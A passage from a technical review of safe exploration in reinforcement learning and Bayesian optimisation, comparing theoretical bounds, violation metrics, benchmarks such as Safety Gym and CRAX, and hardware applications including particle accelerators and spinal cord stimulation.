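Here the safety constraint adds a separate term to the bound, whereas under strict feasibility it multiplied the whole bound. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, which corresponds to a horizon of about 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.05$, both terms in the brackets are 400, so the constraint doubles the bound. If $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.1, the reward term rises to 10,000 and the constraint adds only 4%.

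Lu and Yi caution that the safety terms are not directly comparable, because the two kinds of bound define the safety margin differently. Their result also depends on the strong assumptions that each action has only a small, fixed number of possible outcomes and that the learner has a planning routine that can find the best policy among those that pass the check. An efficient routine of this kind may not exist.

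The method was tested on a small simulated power grid with a battery, where lines could be overloaded beyond a set severity in at most 15% of runs. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, it chose the best available policy in all 60 trials. A second method limited the average overload instead. To guarantee the 15% limit from an average alone, it had to keep the average at or below 15% of the permitted severity. It could not certify any policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and even with a million its reward was slightly lower. In this test, limiting the probability of a severe overload directly took fewer samples than limiting the average.

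### Why safety is nearly free in some results and costly in others

Four of these bounds use an expected-cost limit and can be put on the same scale. The table shows how much each exceeds a comparable bound without the safety requirement, for a robot with a horizon of 10, a Slater constant of 2 and a baseline that is 1 below the limit.

| What has to meet the limit | Factor in episodes |
|---|---|
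| The final policy, to within $\varepsilon$ (Liu and colleagues) | 1 |
| The final policy, exactly (Liu and colleagues) | 25 |
| Every learning policy, with the reward unknown (Huang and colleagues) | 25, plus a term that does not depend on $\varepsilon$ |
| Every learning policy, while earning reward (Bura and colleagues) | 100 |

Huang and colleagues' result and Liu and colleagues' strict bound contain the same factor, which quadruples when the slack is halved. The first suggests that a safety constraint barely slows learning and the second that it slows learning a lot, because Huang and colleagues treat the slack as fixed, while Liu and colleagues examine what happens as it shrinks.

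The owner can avoid most of the extra episodes that strict feasibility requires by accepting a lower reward. Suppose the robot uses the relaxed method with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a limit of 4.5 instead of 5. Its final policy may exceed 4.5 by up to 0.5, so it meets the real limit with the same high probability, and the robot needs only a twenty-fifth as many episodes. But its reward is close to that of the best policy under a limit of 4.5, which can be up to 2.5 lower than that of the best policy under a limit of 5. Most of the extra episodes under strict feasibility therefore go towards using the last 0.5 of the limit. Lu and Yi make a similar concession by comparing their policy only with policies that keep a margin of $\rho$, which helps to explain why the safety constraint has so little effect on their bound.

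This approach does not help when every learning policy has to be safe, because the robot still has to explore from its baseline. A baseline that averages 3 steps in crowded aisles instead of 4 cuts DOPE's factor from 100 to 25, but no baseline can have a larger margin than $\zeta$. If even the safest policy only just meets the limit, $\zeta$ is zero, and the bounds for strict feasibility, DOPE and SWEET all become infinite. The operator of the one-dial machine was stuck in the same way when the only seed was setting 4.

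## How should the two kinds of method be evaluated?

Studies so far report regret, the number of trials before stopping, crashes, or the share of the achievable reward obtained. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The table lists the common measures.

| Measure | Suits | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regret: shortfall of the final choice | Final-safety methods, and safety-first methods whose trials have no value in themselves | Everything that happened before the final choice |
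| Cumulative regret: shortfall added up over all trials | Both, if people depend on the results during learning | Violations, because an unsafe trial can have a high objective |
| Number of violations | Safety-first methods, where it should be zero, and failure budgets | How severe they were |
| Total size of violations | Final-safety methods, if damage grows with the excess | Whether there was one severe violation or many slight ones |
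| Worst single violation | Both, if one severe violation could end the work | How often violations happened |
| Cost during training | Reinforcement learning that allows some violations | When the cost arose, and whether it exceeded the limit |
| Number of safety measurements | Safety-first methods | The cost of reaching each place to measure it |
| Computing time | Both, if the processor is small or decisions are urgent | The number of trials and the harm they did |

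Different measures of violation can rank the same two runs differently. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks a simulated lactate level that should stay below 4 mmol/L. Suppose one policy leaves it at 5 for six hours and another leaves it at 10 for one hour. The excess added up over time is 6 in both cases, but the first policy is unsafe for six times as long and the second has twice the peak. The benchmark therefore reports the share of safe time, the duration of violations, the peak level and the accumulated excess.

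*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes that break the limit and the average excess among those episodes. The average excess can get worse when a method improves. If three episodes exceed the limit by 1, 1 and 10, the average excess is 4. A method that avoids the two slight violations raises it to 10.

A low violation count may also mean that the learner attempted very little. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, notes that a robot that stalls early looks safe only because it never reached the dangerous part of the task. If one robot lifts 100 glasses and breaks 5, and another lifts 2 and breaks 1, the second has fewer violations but breaks half the glasses it lifts, compared with 5% for the first. SafeManip divides the number of violations by the number of opportunities to commit one,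 and also reports the number of opportunities.

### When violations cancel

In their analysis of constrained Markov decision processes, Liu and colleagues measure the violation over $K$ episodes as

$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - b)\Big]_+,$$

where $C_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, $b$ is the limit, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative number with zero. Suppose the limit is 10, and two episodes have costs of 14 and 6. The first is 4 above the limit and the second 4 below, so the total violation is zero. The stricter measure adds up only the excesses,

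$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} [C_k - b]_+,$$

and gives 4. If the agent alternates between these two policies for 1,000 episodes, the first measure is still zero and the second is 2,000.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) already distinguished the two measures and called the effect "error cancellations". A bound on the excesses also bounds the first measure, but the reverse is not true. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues do not consider it safe in practice to make up for a violation in one episode with extra caution in another. Their position is hard to dispute when a violation injures someone, because caution in other episodes does not undo the injury.

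Common algorithms do alternate like this. Many, including that of Liu and colleagues, keep adjusting the weight on cost, so the policy can swing back and forth across the limit. In the experiments in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), the standard algorithm's average error shrank, but it kept violating the constraint throughout. With a modified version, the policy stabilized. Good bounds are also possible without cancellation. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that the sum of excesses can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of episodes.

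The stricter measure still uses each policy's *expected* cost, so a policy's low-cost runs can offset its high-cost ones. The delivery robot's mixed policy has an excess of zero, although one trip in five is far over the limit. Researchers have to record the cost of each trip to count the bad ones.

### Which optimum counts as zero regret

On the machine with one dial, a safety-first method ends at a setting with a value of 5. Its regret is 0 compared with the best setting in the reachable safe set, and 3 compared with the best safe setting overall, which has a value of 8. Over 100 further trials at the same setting, its cumulative regret is 0 by the first standard and 300 by the second. A final-safety method that ends at the setting with a value of 8 has a regret of −3 by the first standard and 0 by the second.

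The first standard also depends on what the operator knew at the start. Adding setting 7.5 as a seed raises the reachable optimum to 8. A method that still ended at 5 would have a regret of 3, although its result is the same. Two studies with different seeds can therefore report the same regret for very different results.

Both numbers are useful. The regret against the reachable optimum measures how well a method used its starting information, but it leaves out the loss that no safety-first method with that seed could have avoided. That loss is the difference between the two standards, here 3. The second number includes it, so reporting only that number wrongly attributes the loss to the method.

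Regret is not a useful measure when the final choice is unsafe, because an unsafe setting can have a higher objective value than any safe one, which makes its regret negative. Researchers should therefore check whether the final choice is safe before they compare its value. On real equipment, they usually know neither optimum and can only compare the result with a baseline such as careful manual tuning.

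### Safety Gym and cost over the whole of training

In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, researchers mostly compare methods on shared simulated tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early and influential set of these tasks. A simple point-shaped robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered space, and the layout changes in every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) reported the first experiments, in which each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost limit of 25.

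"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposed three measures: the final policy's average return (its total reward per episode), its average cost, and the *cost rate*, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. If the limit is a cost of 25 per 1000-step episode, a cost rate of at most $25/1000 = 0.025$ means that training episodes met the limit on average.

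Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate to a sum of excesses because equal costs usually mean equal risk, whether or not they exceed a threshold. The cost rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They admitted two weaknesses. A much longer run can average away harm done early in training, and a run with wild swings can have the same rate as a steady one, which is the cancellation problem again. For example, if half the episodes have a cost of 45 and the other half 5, the cost rate is exactly 0.025, the same as if every episode had a cost of 25.

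Agents whose final policy breaks the cost limit rank below all agents whose final policy meets it. Among agents that meet the limit, one beats another if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. The table shows averages over 18 environments relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The two "Lagrangian" methods add an adjustable penalty for cost, and CPO tries to enforce the limit at every update.

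| | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO has the highest return of the three constrained methods but ranks below the other two because it clearly breaks the limit. The rule does not rank the two Lagrangian methods against each other, because one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian was fairly safe (a cost rate of 0.218) but accomplished nothing (a return of 0.0).

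These methods allow unsafe trials instead of putting safety first. Ray and colleagues wrote that standard algorithms without a memory of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". The cost rate measures how much unsafe experience a method needs.

### What replaced Safety Gym

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) is the direct successor and has become the most widely used benchmark of this kind. Its main results table gives each method's reward and its cost relative to the limit, but not its cost over the whole of training. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared methods on Safety-Gymnasium by their reward and cost over the last 50 training episodes, along with a probability of safety. These figures suit the final-safety formulation but do not measure safe exploration. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, kept the cost rate.

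*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) makes this complaint about the benchmarks in general and proposes measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in different parts of training. It also notes that in some tasks the episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent can lower its cost per episode by falling early.

The newest successor measures training again. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which made it 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium at its peak. Their measure of violation during training adds up only the excess over the limit $d$:

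$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\, 0\big)\,dt,$$

where $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The run that alternates between 45 and 5 has an average excess of 10, so its score is $10/25 = 0.4$, whereas a steady run at 25 scores zero.

Of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined in this way, P3O learned fastest on average, but it also had the most violation during training on seven of the eight tasks. On a task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, its average excess over the cost budget was larger than the budget itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the limit while learning this task, but all four met it at the end, so a table of final results would show no difference in safety.

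Fast simulation also makes it easier to repeat experiments. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest level and checked how precise the average would have been with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to give similar results, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. The Safety Gym results came from three runs per environment.

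Other recent work looks at when violations happen. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the worst violation rate in any window of 1,000 steps. A run with 1,000 violations in 100,000 steps has an overall rate of 1%, but if they all happen in a row after the environment changes, the worst window has a rate of 100%. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the point in training by which 90% of the violations had occurred, and *CSPO* (2026) measures how long a method takes to return to the limit.

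### SHAPO: training cost as the main aim

Most deep methods treat the cost incurred during training as a side effect. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes reducing it the "primary objective" of safe exploration. If training passes through the policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, the agent should keep the sum of their expected costs low while still learning a policy with a high return. A second aim is to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost.

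SHAPO changes how an existing algorithm updates its policy. An ordinary update calculates which small change to the network's parameters would most improve the objective, such as reward minus weighted cost, and makes that change. SHAPO adds a detour:

1. It moves the parameters a short way in the direction that makes the objective *worse*, keeping the policy's behaviour close to the original.
2. It calculates the best direction for improvement from there.
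3. It goes back to the original parameters and changes them in that direction.

The detour matters most where the agent has little data, because small changes to the network can have large effects there. Mani and colleagues calculate its effect in a simple case where the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution. With a detour of 0.1 and an action three standard deviations from the mean, their formula makes the correction about 30% larger than usual if the action turned out worse than average, and about 24% smaller if it turned out better. For an action one standard deviation from the mean, the correction changes by only 1% either way. The agent therefore reacts more strongly to rare bad results than to rare good ones. A result can also count as bad because its reward is low, since the objective combines reward and cost.

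SHAPO was tested by adding it to four existing methods. Two of the tasks came from Safety Gym and used a cost limit of 10, with training lasting 10 million steps. In the other two, a four-legged and a two-legged robot had to run fast for 5 million steps in total, and every fall counted as a violation. Over five runs each, SHAPO improved safety, return or both in every comparison. On one Safety Gym task, it lowered the cost rate of the safest existing method without reducing its return. It also made high-cost episodes rarer, although the worst 5% of episodes on the two-legged robot still had about one fall each. SHAPO increased the training time of one method from 85 to 100 minutes.

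A single comparison of cost and return would not be enough to show an improvement, because any agent can lower its cost by doing less. Mani and colleagues therefore varied the initial weight on cost in one of the methods. Raising this weight lowers both return and cost. Plotting return against cost for each weight gives a trade-off curve, or *Pareto frontier*, made up of the results that no other result beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. SHAPO shifted the whole curve towards higher return and lower cost, which more caution alone could not do.

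Mani and colleagues tuned SHAPO's own two settings but left those of the original methods at their published values, which gives SHAPO some advantage. The reported costs also exclude the tuning runs, which on a real robot would add to the total that SHAPO is supposed to keep low.

SHAPO allows violations and guarantees no bound on them, so it is not a safety-first method. It goes beyond the final-safety formulation by also counting the harm done during training. Its total includes cost from episodes that stay below the limit. If the limit is 10, an agent that incurs a cost of 9 in every episode never breaks the limit but adds 9 to the total each time.

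### Why one score cannot rank methods with different goals

In the 2019 comparison by Turchetta and colleagues, GoOSE took fewer measurements and SEO travelled a route with a much lower cost. A NeurIPS reviewer remarked that these differences "correspond to the respective objectives" of the two methods. In the final results of Tomilin and colleagues, different methods also did well on different measures. Over 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit more often than P3O (96% against 71%) but had the best safe result less often (in 2 combinations against 8).

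A single score has to set a penalty for each violation, and the methods' ranking depends on that penalty. On the one-dial machine, expected improvement with constraints ends at 8 after two violations, and SafeOpt ends at 5 after none. If the score is the final value minus a penalty per violation, expected improvement with constraints scores higher when the penalty is below 1.5, and SafeOpt does when it is above. Readers who know the penalty can calculate the score from the final value and the number of violations, but they can't recover those two figures from the score.

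Simple regret has the same problem when used alone. As Wendl and colleagues point out, it ignores poor performance during learning, which matters for a robot already at work but not for one in a test hall.

### A minimum report

Studies of both kinds would be comparable if each gave the following for every method:

1. The safety limit, what it applies to (a measurement, a step, or the average cost of an episode), and whether the learner may break it during learning.
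2. What the learner had at the start: the safe seed or baseline policy, the assumed constants and any earlier data. This includes tuning runs and the violations they caused.
3. The value and safety of the final choice, measured in new trials, and the share of runs that ended with an unsafe choice.
4. Regret against both the reachable optimum and the best safe choice. If these are unknown, the value of a named alternative, such as manual tuning.
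5. The number of violations, the sum of the excesses without cancellation, the worst violation, and when they happened. If the learner can avoid the dangerous part of the task, also the number of opportunities.
6. Trials of the objective, safety measurements and computing time, each separately, plus travel if the learner has to move.
7. Results at several levels of caution, if the method has such a setting.
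8. The number of independent runs and the spread between them.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each method's trained policies on 10,000 episodes from ten training runs, and reports the share of safe episodes, the largest violation and the accumulated excess. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports computing time and the running total of violations during training.

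The number of runs matters most for safety-first methods, because their guarantee covers a whole run. Ten runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26% per run. To support a claim of at most 5% at the same confidence, researchers need 59 runs without a violation. That many runs are easy to do in a simulator but rarely possible on a real machine, so the claim there depends mostly on the assumptions in the second item.

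## When is each formulation appropriate?

The choice depends mainly on how much harm an unsafe trial can do. The operator gains little by forbidding unsafe trials if the only loss is the trial itself, but no saving in trials justifies risking someone's life. Most applications lie between these extremes, where the choice also depends on what the operator knows at the start, the shape of the safe region and how reliable the model is.

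### The deciding conditions

**Harm.** An unsafe trial can waste time, damage parts or harm someone's health. It can also end the learning, even if the broken part is cheap. An operator can replace a broken drill bit and continue, but if a cheap prototype breaks and nobody can replace it before the deadline, the work stops. An operator with such a prototype has a failure budget of zero and has to put safety first.

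Safety-first methods can't start without a seed, a setting already known to be safe, and a seed at the safety limit barely helps. If nobody knows a safe setting for a new machine, the operator has to find one by other means, such as a physical calculation or a trial at very low power, or accept that the first trials may be unsafe.

**Separate safe areas.** If the safe region may consist of several pieces, a safety-first method can get stuck in a piece that doesn't contain the best option. To avoid this, the operator needs either a known safe starting point in each piece or permission to make a few unsafe trials.

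Allowing unsafe trials is appropriate when an accurate simulator is available, because they harm nobody there. Many systems have no simulator that is accurate enough.

**Trust in the model.** A safety-first guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption being correct. If nobody can justify the limit $L$ or the kernel, the trials are only cautious, and the operator should expect some violations, as in the SafeOpt runs of Fiedler and colleagues. Where unsafe trials do serious harm, this doubt does not justify allowing them, and the operator needs protection that does not depend on the model. Methods that allow unsafe trials use the same kind of model, but they can correct it with the reading from a bad trial if the trial did little damage.

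### A break-even rule

If the operator can express harm in the same unit as the cost of a trial, the choice becomes a calculation. Let $N_{\text{safe}}$ be the number of trials that a safety-first method needs and $N_{\text{free}}$ the number for a method that may make unsafe trials. Let $V$ be the expected number of violations by the second method, $h$ the harm from each one and $c$ the cost of an ordinary trial. Allowing unsafe trials is cheaper if

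$$V h < (N_{\text{safe}} - N_{\text{free}})\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{h}{c} < \frac{N_{\text{safe}} - N_{\text{free}}}{V}.$$

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even harm, measured in trials.

In the 2023 bandit experiment by Shang and colleagues, the unconstrained method made about 1,790 unsafe trials, and the safe method took about 2,340 more trials in total. The safe method is therefore the better choice if one unsafe trial is worse than about $2{,}340/1{,}790 \approx 1.3$ extra ordinary trials. It is unclear whether the totals include the 800 safe trials at the start. If they do, only about 1,040 trials were unsafe, and the threshold rises to about 2.2.

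Both values are low. In the quadcopter test by Menn and colleagues, the median crash used up as much time as two extra flips, not counting damage. That test used a different method on a different problem, but it suggests that real harm can easily reach this level.

The result depends heavily on $V$. If the unconstrained method had saved the same 2,340 trials with only 20 violations, the break-even harm would have been 117 trials. The real figures come from a single problem that the researchers built around an informative but unsafe option.

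The unconstrained method is also not a proper final-safety method. A proper one would need extra trials to check its recommendation, which would lower the break-even harm. But it might also avoid violations that provide no useful information, which would raise the break-even harm. This experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

The rule so far assumes that both methods find equally good answers. If they don't, the difference counts every time someone uses the result. For $m$ uses, the condition becomes

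$$V h < (N_{\text{safe}} - N_{\text{free}})\,c + m\,(f_{\text{free}} - f_{\text{safe}}),$$

where the last two terms are the values of the final choices. On the machine with one dial, expected improvement with constraints reached a value of 8 after two violations, while SafeOpt stopped at 5. If the machine will run 1,000 times at the chosen setting, the difference is worth 3,000 units, and each violation could do up to 1,500 units of harm before SafeOpt became the better choice (assuming equal numbers of trials). The operator doesn't know in advance that a better range exists, though. If they give it a 10% chance, the expected gain is 300 units and the acceptable harm per violation drops to about 150.

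### Where the rule fails

The rule adds up average harm, which can be badly misleading when one violation ends everything. Suppose each unsafe trial in the bandit experiment had a one in a thousand chance of destroying the machine, and the machine was worth 1,000 trials. The expected harm per unsafe trial is then one trial, which is below 1.3, so the rule favours allowing unsafe trials. But the chance that the machine survives all 1,790 is

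$$0.999^{1790} \approx 17\%.$$

An operator who can buy replacements at that price comes out ahead on average, losing about 1.8 machines, worth 1,790 trials, and saving 2,340 trials. An operator with only one machine faces the same expected harm, but has an 83% chance of losing it and probably getting no answer.

When a violation could injure or kill someone, the operator can't weigh the harm against the trials saved, because no number of saved trials justifies a death. The people who would be hurt are also usually not the ones who benefit from saving trials. The operator instead has to estimate the probability of any violation during the whole run and decide whether it is acceptable.

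Even a safety-first method does not bring the probability of failure to zero. A tolerated failure probability $\delta$ of 1% per run may suit a laboratory robot but is far too high if a failure kills someone. In the valid formula that Fiedler and colleagues tested, with a complexity bound of 10, reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the starting multiplier from about 13.0 to about 15.3, which widens the initial confidence bounds by only 17%. But $\delta$ does not cover the chance that the complexity bound or the kernel is wrong, and for a real machine that chance may be much larger than one in a million.

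Where a violation could kill, the learner needs a safeguard that works independently of it, such as a fixed limit on force or current. Stenger and colleagues point out that limits known in advance are easy to respect, because the computer can check each setting before the experiment.

### What engineers do on real hardware

The review by Stenger and colleagues shows how engineers have chosen in practice. Its 110 hardware studies appeared in 2025 or earlier.

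| Formulation | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian optimisation, with neither constraints nor any other extension | 57 |
| Unknown constraints, with violations allowed during tuning | 10 |
| Crash constraints | 5 |
| Safe exploration | 16 |

Three studies appear in both the second and third rows, so 12 different studies modelled constraints or crashes while allowing violations, compared with 16 that used safe exploration. The remaining studies used other extensions, such as several objectives at once.

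The 57 studies in the first row did not necessarily accept harm. Engineers usually choose the range of settings that the computer may search, and if nothing in that range can do damage, the search needs no safety constraint. But some experiments in the row did involve crashes. At least three of these studies gave failed trials a fixed bad score or used the data from before the crash.

Matching the review's list of applications with its list of formulations shows where engineers put safety first:

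| Application | Studies | Of which with safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotors | 5 | 3 |
| Industrial machines and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Locomotion, mostly legged robots | 28 | 2 |
| Medical devices | 17 | 0 |

The contrast between quadrotors and walking robots fits the condition about harm, since a walking robot usually falls over when it fails, while a quadrotor falls out of the air. The zero for medical devices is more surprising, but many of these studies tuned exoskeletons and prostheses, where fixed limits on the settings may be enough. The review also focuses on control and robotics venues, so it may have missed medical work published elsewhere.

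### Simulations and hyperparameter tuning

Unsafe trials are clearly appropriate when the system being tested is a computer program. Kim and colleagues call the crash of a computationally demanding simulation a relatively innocuous event. Each crash wastes computing time, so a method should still avoid needless ones, but a researcher can allow many of them.

The same applies to hyperparameter tuning, the choice of settings that control how a machine-learning model trains. When Hernández-Lobato and colleagues tuned a neural network that had to answer within 2 milliseconds, a network that took 3 milliseconds broke the constraint but did no other harm. Here $h$ is close to zero, so a safety-first method is worth using only if it is at least as fast as a method that allows unsafe trials and finds an equally good answer. It may be slower and find a worse answer, because the good settings can lie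 in a separate safe region.

### Are unsafe trials unfit for live robots?

The hardware studies support the NeurIPS reviewer's objection to unsafe exploration on live robots only in some cases.

Marco and colleagues limit their method to cases where failure is "undesired but not catastrophic". Their jumping robot met that condition because it could try again after a bad landing, and it learned well despite its crashes.

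The researchers could also have started with a safety-first method, because they had a safe first jump, which they repeated ten times to measure the noise. But between trials 12 and 34, the crash-tolerant method found mostly high jumps mixed with crashes. A method that stayed away from the current limit might have missed those jumps.

Quadrotor studies have used both formulations, so the type of robot alone does not determine which is appropriate. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, which extends SafeOpt to several constraints, is one of the three safety-first quadrotor studies in the review. Menn and colleagues, however, accepted a few crashes when they tested their method on a quadrotor. The final-safety formulation suits a small aircraft that someone can pick up and restart within about a minute, but not one that carries expensive equipment or flies near people.

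The reviewer's objection is therefore strongest for robots already in service, whose failures can hurt someone or interrupt useful work. It is much weaker for a robust robot in a test hall, even if the robot is real and learns from its own trials.

### Particle accelerators

At a particle accelerator, the choice of formulation depends partly on a protection system that is separate from the learner. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tuned two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland (*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, 2022). One of them, HIPA, produces a proton beam of about 1.3 megawatts. If any of 224 signals crosses its limit, the protection system stops the beam. This is called an *interlock*.

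The break-even rule suits this case because the interlock turns most potentially destructive violations into lost time. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) lists both damage to expensive equipment and time lost to interlocks as reasons for constraints. But Kirschner and colleagues report that restarting is slow and that operators often rule out crossing the safety level at all, so they reject methods that make only the final solution safe.

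The safe method tries only settings certified as safe, and it searches along one line at a time because searching the whole space would be too slow with up to 16 parameters. In a test at low beam intensity with five magnets, a classical search method caused an interlock at trial 12 and Bayesian optimisation without constraints caused one at trial 19, while none of the safe variants caused any. An evolutionary method that ignores safety crossed a warning limit without causing an interlock, and it reduced beam losses about as much as the safe variants did.

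At full intensity, the evolutionary method triggered an interlock and the researchers stopped it after 50 trials. One of the safe variants also triggered an interlock, and its run ended after 110 trials. Another safe variant completed the task twice. These runs used no safety margin, whereas the paper's low-intensity test had used one of 10%. The researchers also combined all 224 signals into one constraint by taking their maximum. The maximum of many smooth functions can have sharp bends, which a Gaussian process fits badly. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that either this poor fit or noise in a signal close to its limit caused the safe variant's interlock.

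Caution sometimes saved time. A safe variant that could jump across the whole certified region took about 1.5 times as long as one limited to small steps, because the machine needed more time to stabilise after each large change. The break-even rule assumes that a trial takes the same time under both methods, so on such a machine the operator should compare hours instead of trials.

At the second machine, the X-ray laser SwissFEL, stray particles can gradually demagnetise the permanent magnets. This damage can build up without any single trial causing a visible failure, so the operator has to limit the total exposure as well as the number of violations.

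### Stimulating the nervous system

Spinal cord stimulation meets most of the conditions for putting safety first. An unsafe trial hurts a patient, and physicians usually know some gentle patterns to start from. The StageOpt trial described earlier shows that a safety-first method can work there.

Trust in the model is the hardest condition to meet. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) warn in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, a simulation study of brain stimulation, that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that the safe limits differ between patients. The benefits are also hard to measure. In one earlier experiment, stimulation shortened reaction times by only 0.185 standard deviations. To estimate an effect of this size with a standard error half as large, a physician would need about $(2/0.185)^2 \approx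 117$ readings at a single setting.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated 1,200 trials per run and gave the optimiser the true safety limit. Standard methods still failed to find the best settings consistently when the effect was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. These methods spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted range, where the model was most uncertain. Changing the model to discourage this made the search reliable for effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations. The study did not test how to learn an unknown limit, but favouring the edges would be especially dangerous in that case, because trials at the edges are the most likely to cross the limit.

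Some clinics let patients compare each setting with the previous one. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, an overview of implanted stimulators, notes that patients' conditions and needs change over time. A setting that was comfortable in the first month may not be in the sixth, so physicians would have to renew safety certificates.

### Learning in simulation first

The two formulations can be combined. The learner first makes unsafe trials in a simulator until it finds a good, safe choice. Engineers then use this choice as the safe seed on the real system, where every trial has to be safe. Stenger and colleagues cite a study of a two-legged robot in which simulation supplied the starting point for safe tuning.

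Simulation can solve the problem of separate safe areas. Suppose a simulator of the machine with one dial shows the second safe range, from 7 to 9. The operator can start at setting 8, 1 unit from both limits. If the simulated limits are wrong by less than 1 unit, the operator gets that setting's value of 8 without any violations on the real machine.

If the error is larger, the first real trial may be unsafe. An optimiser makes such errors more likely to matter, because it can pick a choice that looks good only due to a flaw in the simulator. Stenger and colleagues therefore recommend looking for choices that work across many versions of the simulated system, including one with the worst plausible mismatch with the real system.

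Simulation can also provide a fallback. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, switches to a cautious policy that may come from a simulator. Let $\mu_0$ be the simulator's prediction of what happens next and $u$ the largest error that the engineers consider possible. The policy has to be safe for every system $\tilde{f}$ with

$$|\tilde{f} - \mu_0| \le u.$$

For example, suppose the simulator predicts that a car stops within 10 metres and the engineers allow for an error of 1 metre, so the cautious policy leaves 11 metres. If the real car needs 12 metres on a wet road, the fallback fails when the agent relies on it. Allowing for a larger error makes this less likely, but it also makes the policy slower and more cautious, and if the allowance is too large, there may be no policy that meets the safety requirement.

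A third option is to build the simulator's predictions into the statistical model and correct them with real measurements. *Cautious Bayesian Optimization* (Girbés-Juan, Moll and colleagues, 2023) does this for a line-following robot and requires a high probability of safety during fine-tuning. However, if the simulator overestimates the safety margin, the model may classify unsafe settings as safe before there are any real measurements near them. The paper does not show how serious this problem is on real equipment, because its experiments also took place in a simulator.

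Some recent methods use language models, a newer source of prior knowledge, to suggest the first trials. Stenger and colleagues see important open questions about the safety and reliability of this approach, and want thorough tests on real hardware.

Kirschner and colleagues write that accelerator simulations are typically too inaccurate for tuning. They ran their first tests on the real machine with a beam current of 100 microamperes, about 5% of the production level, where losses were lower and left more room below the limits. They also recommend checking the model after measuring the first safe setting, before the learner moves away from it. The operator plots the region that the model already classifies as safe and shows it to someone who knows the machine. If the region looks too large, the operator shortens the distance over which the model generalises, and the safe region then grows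 in smaller steps.
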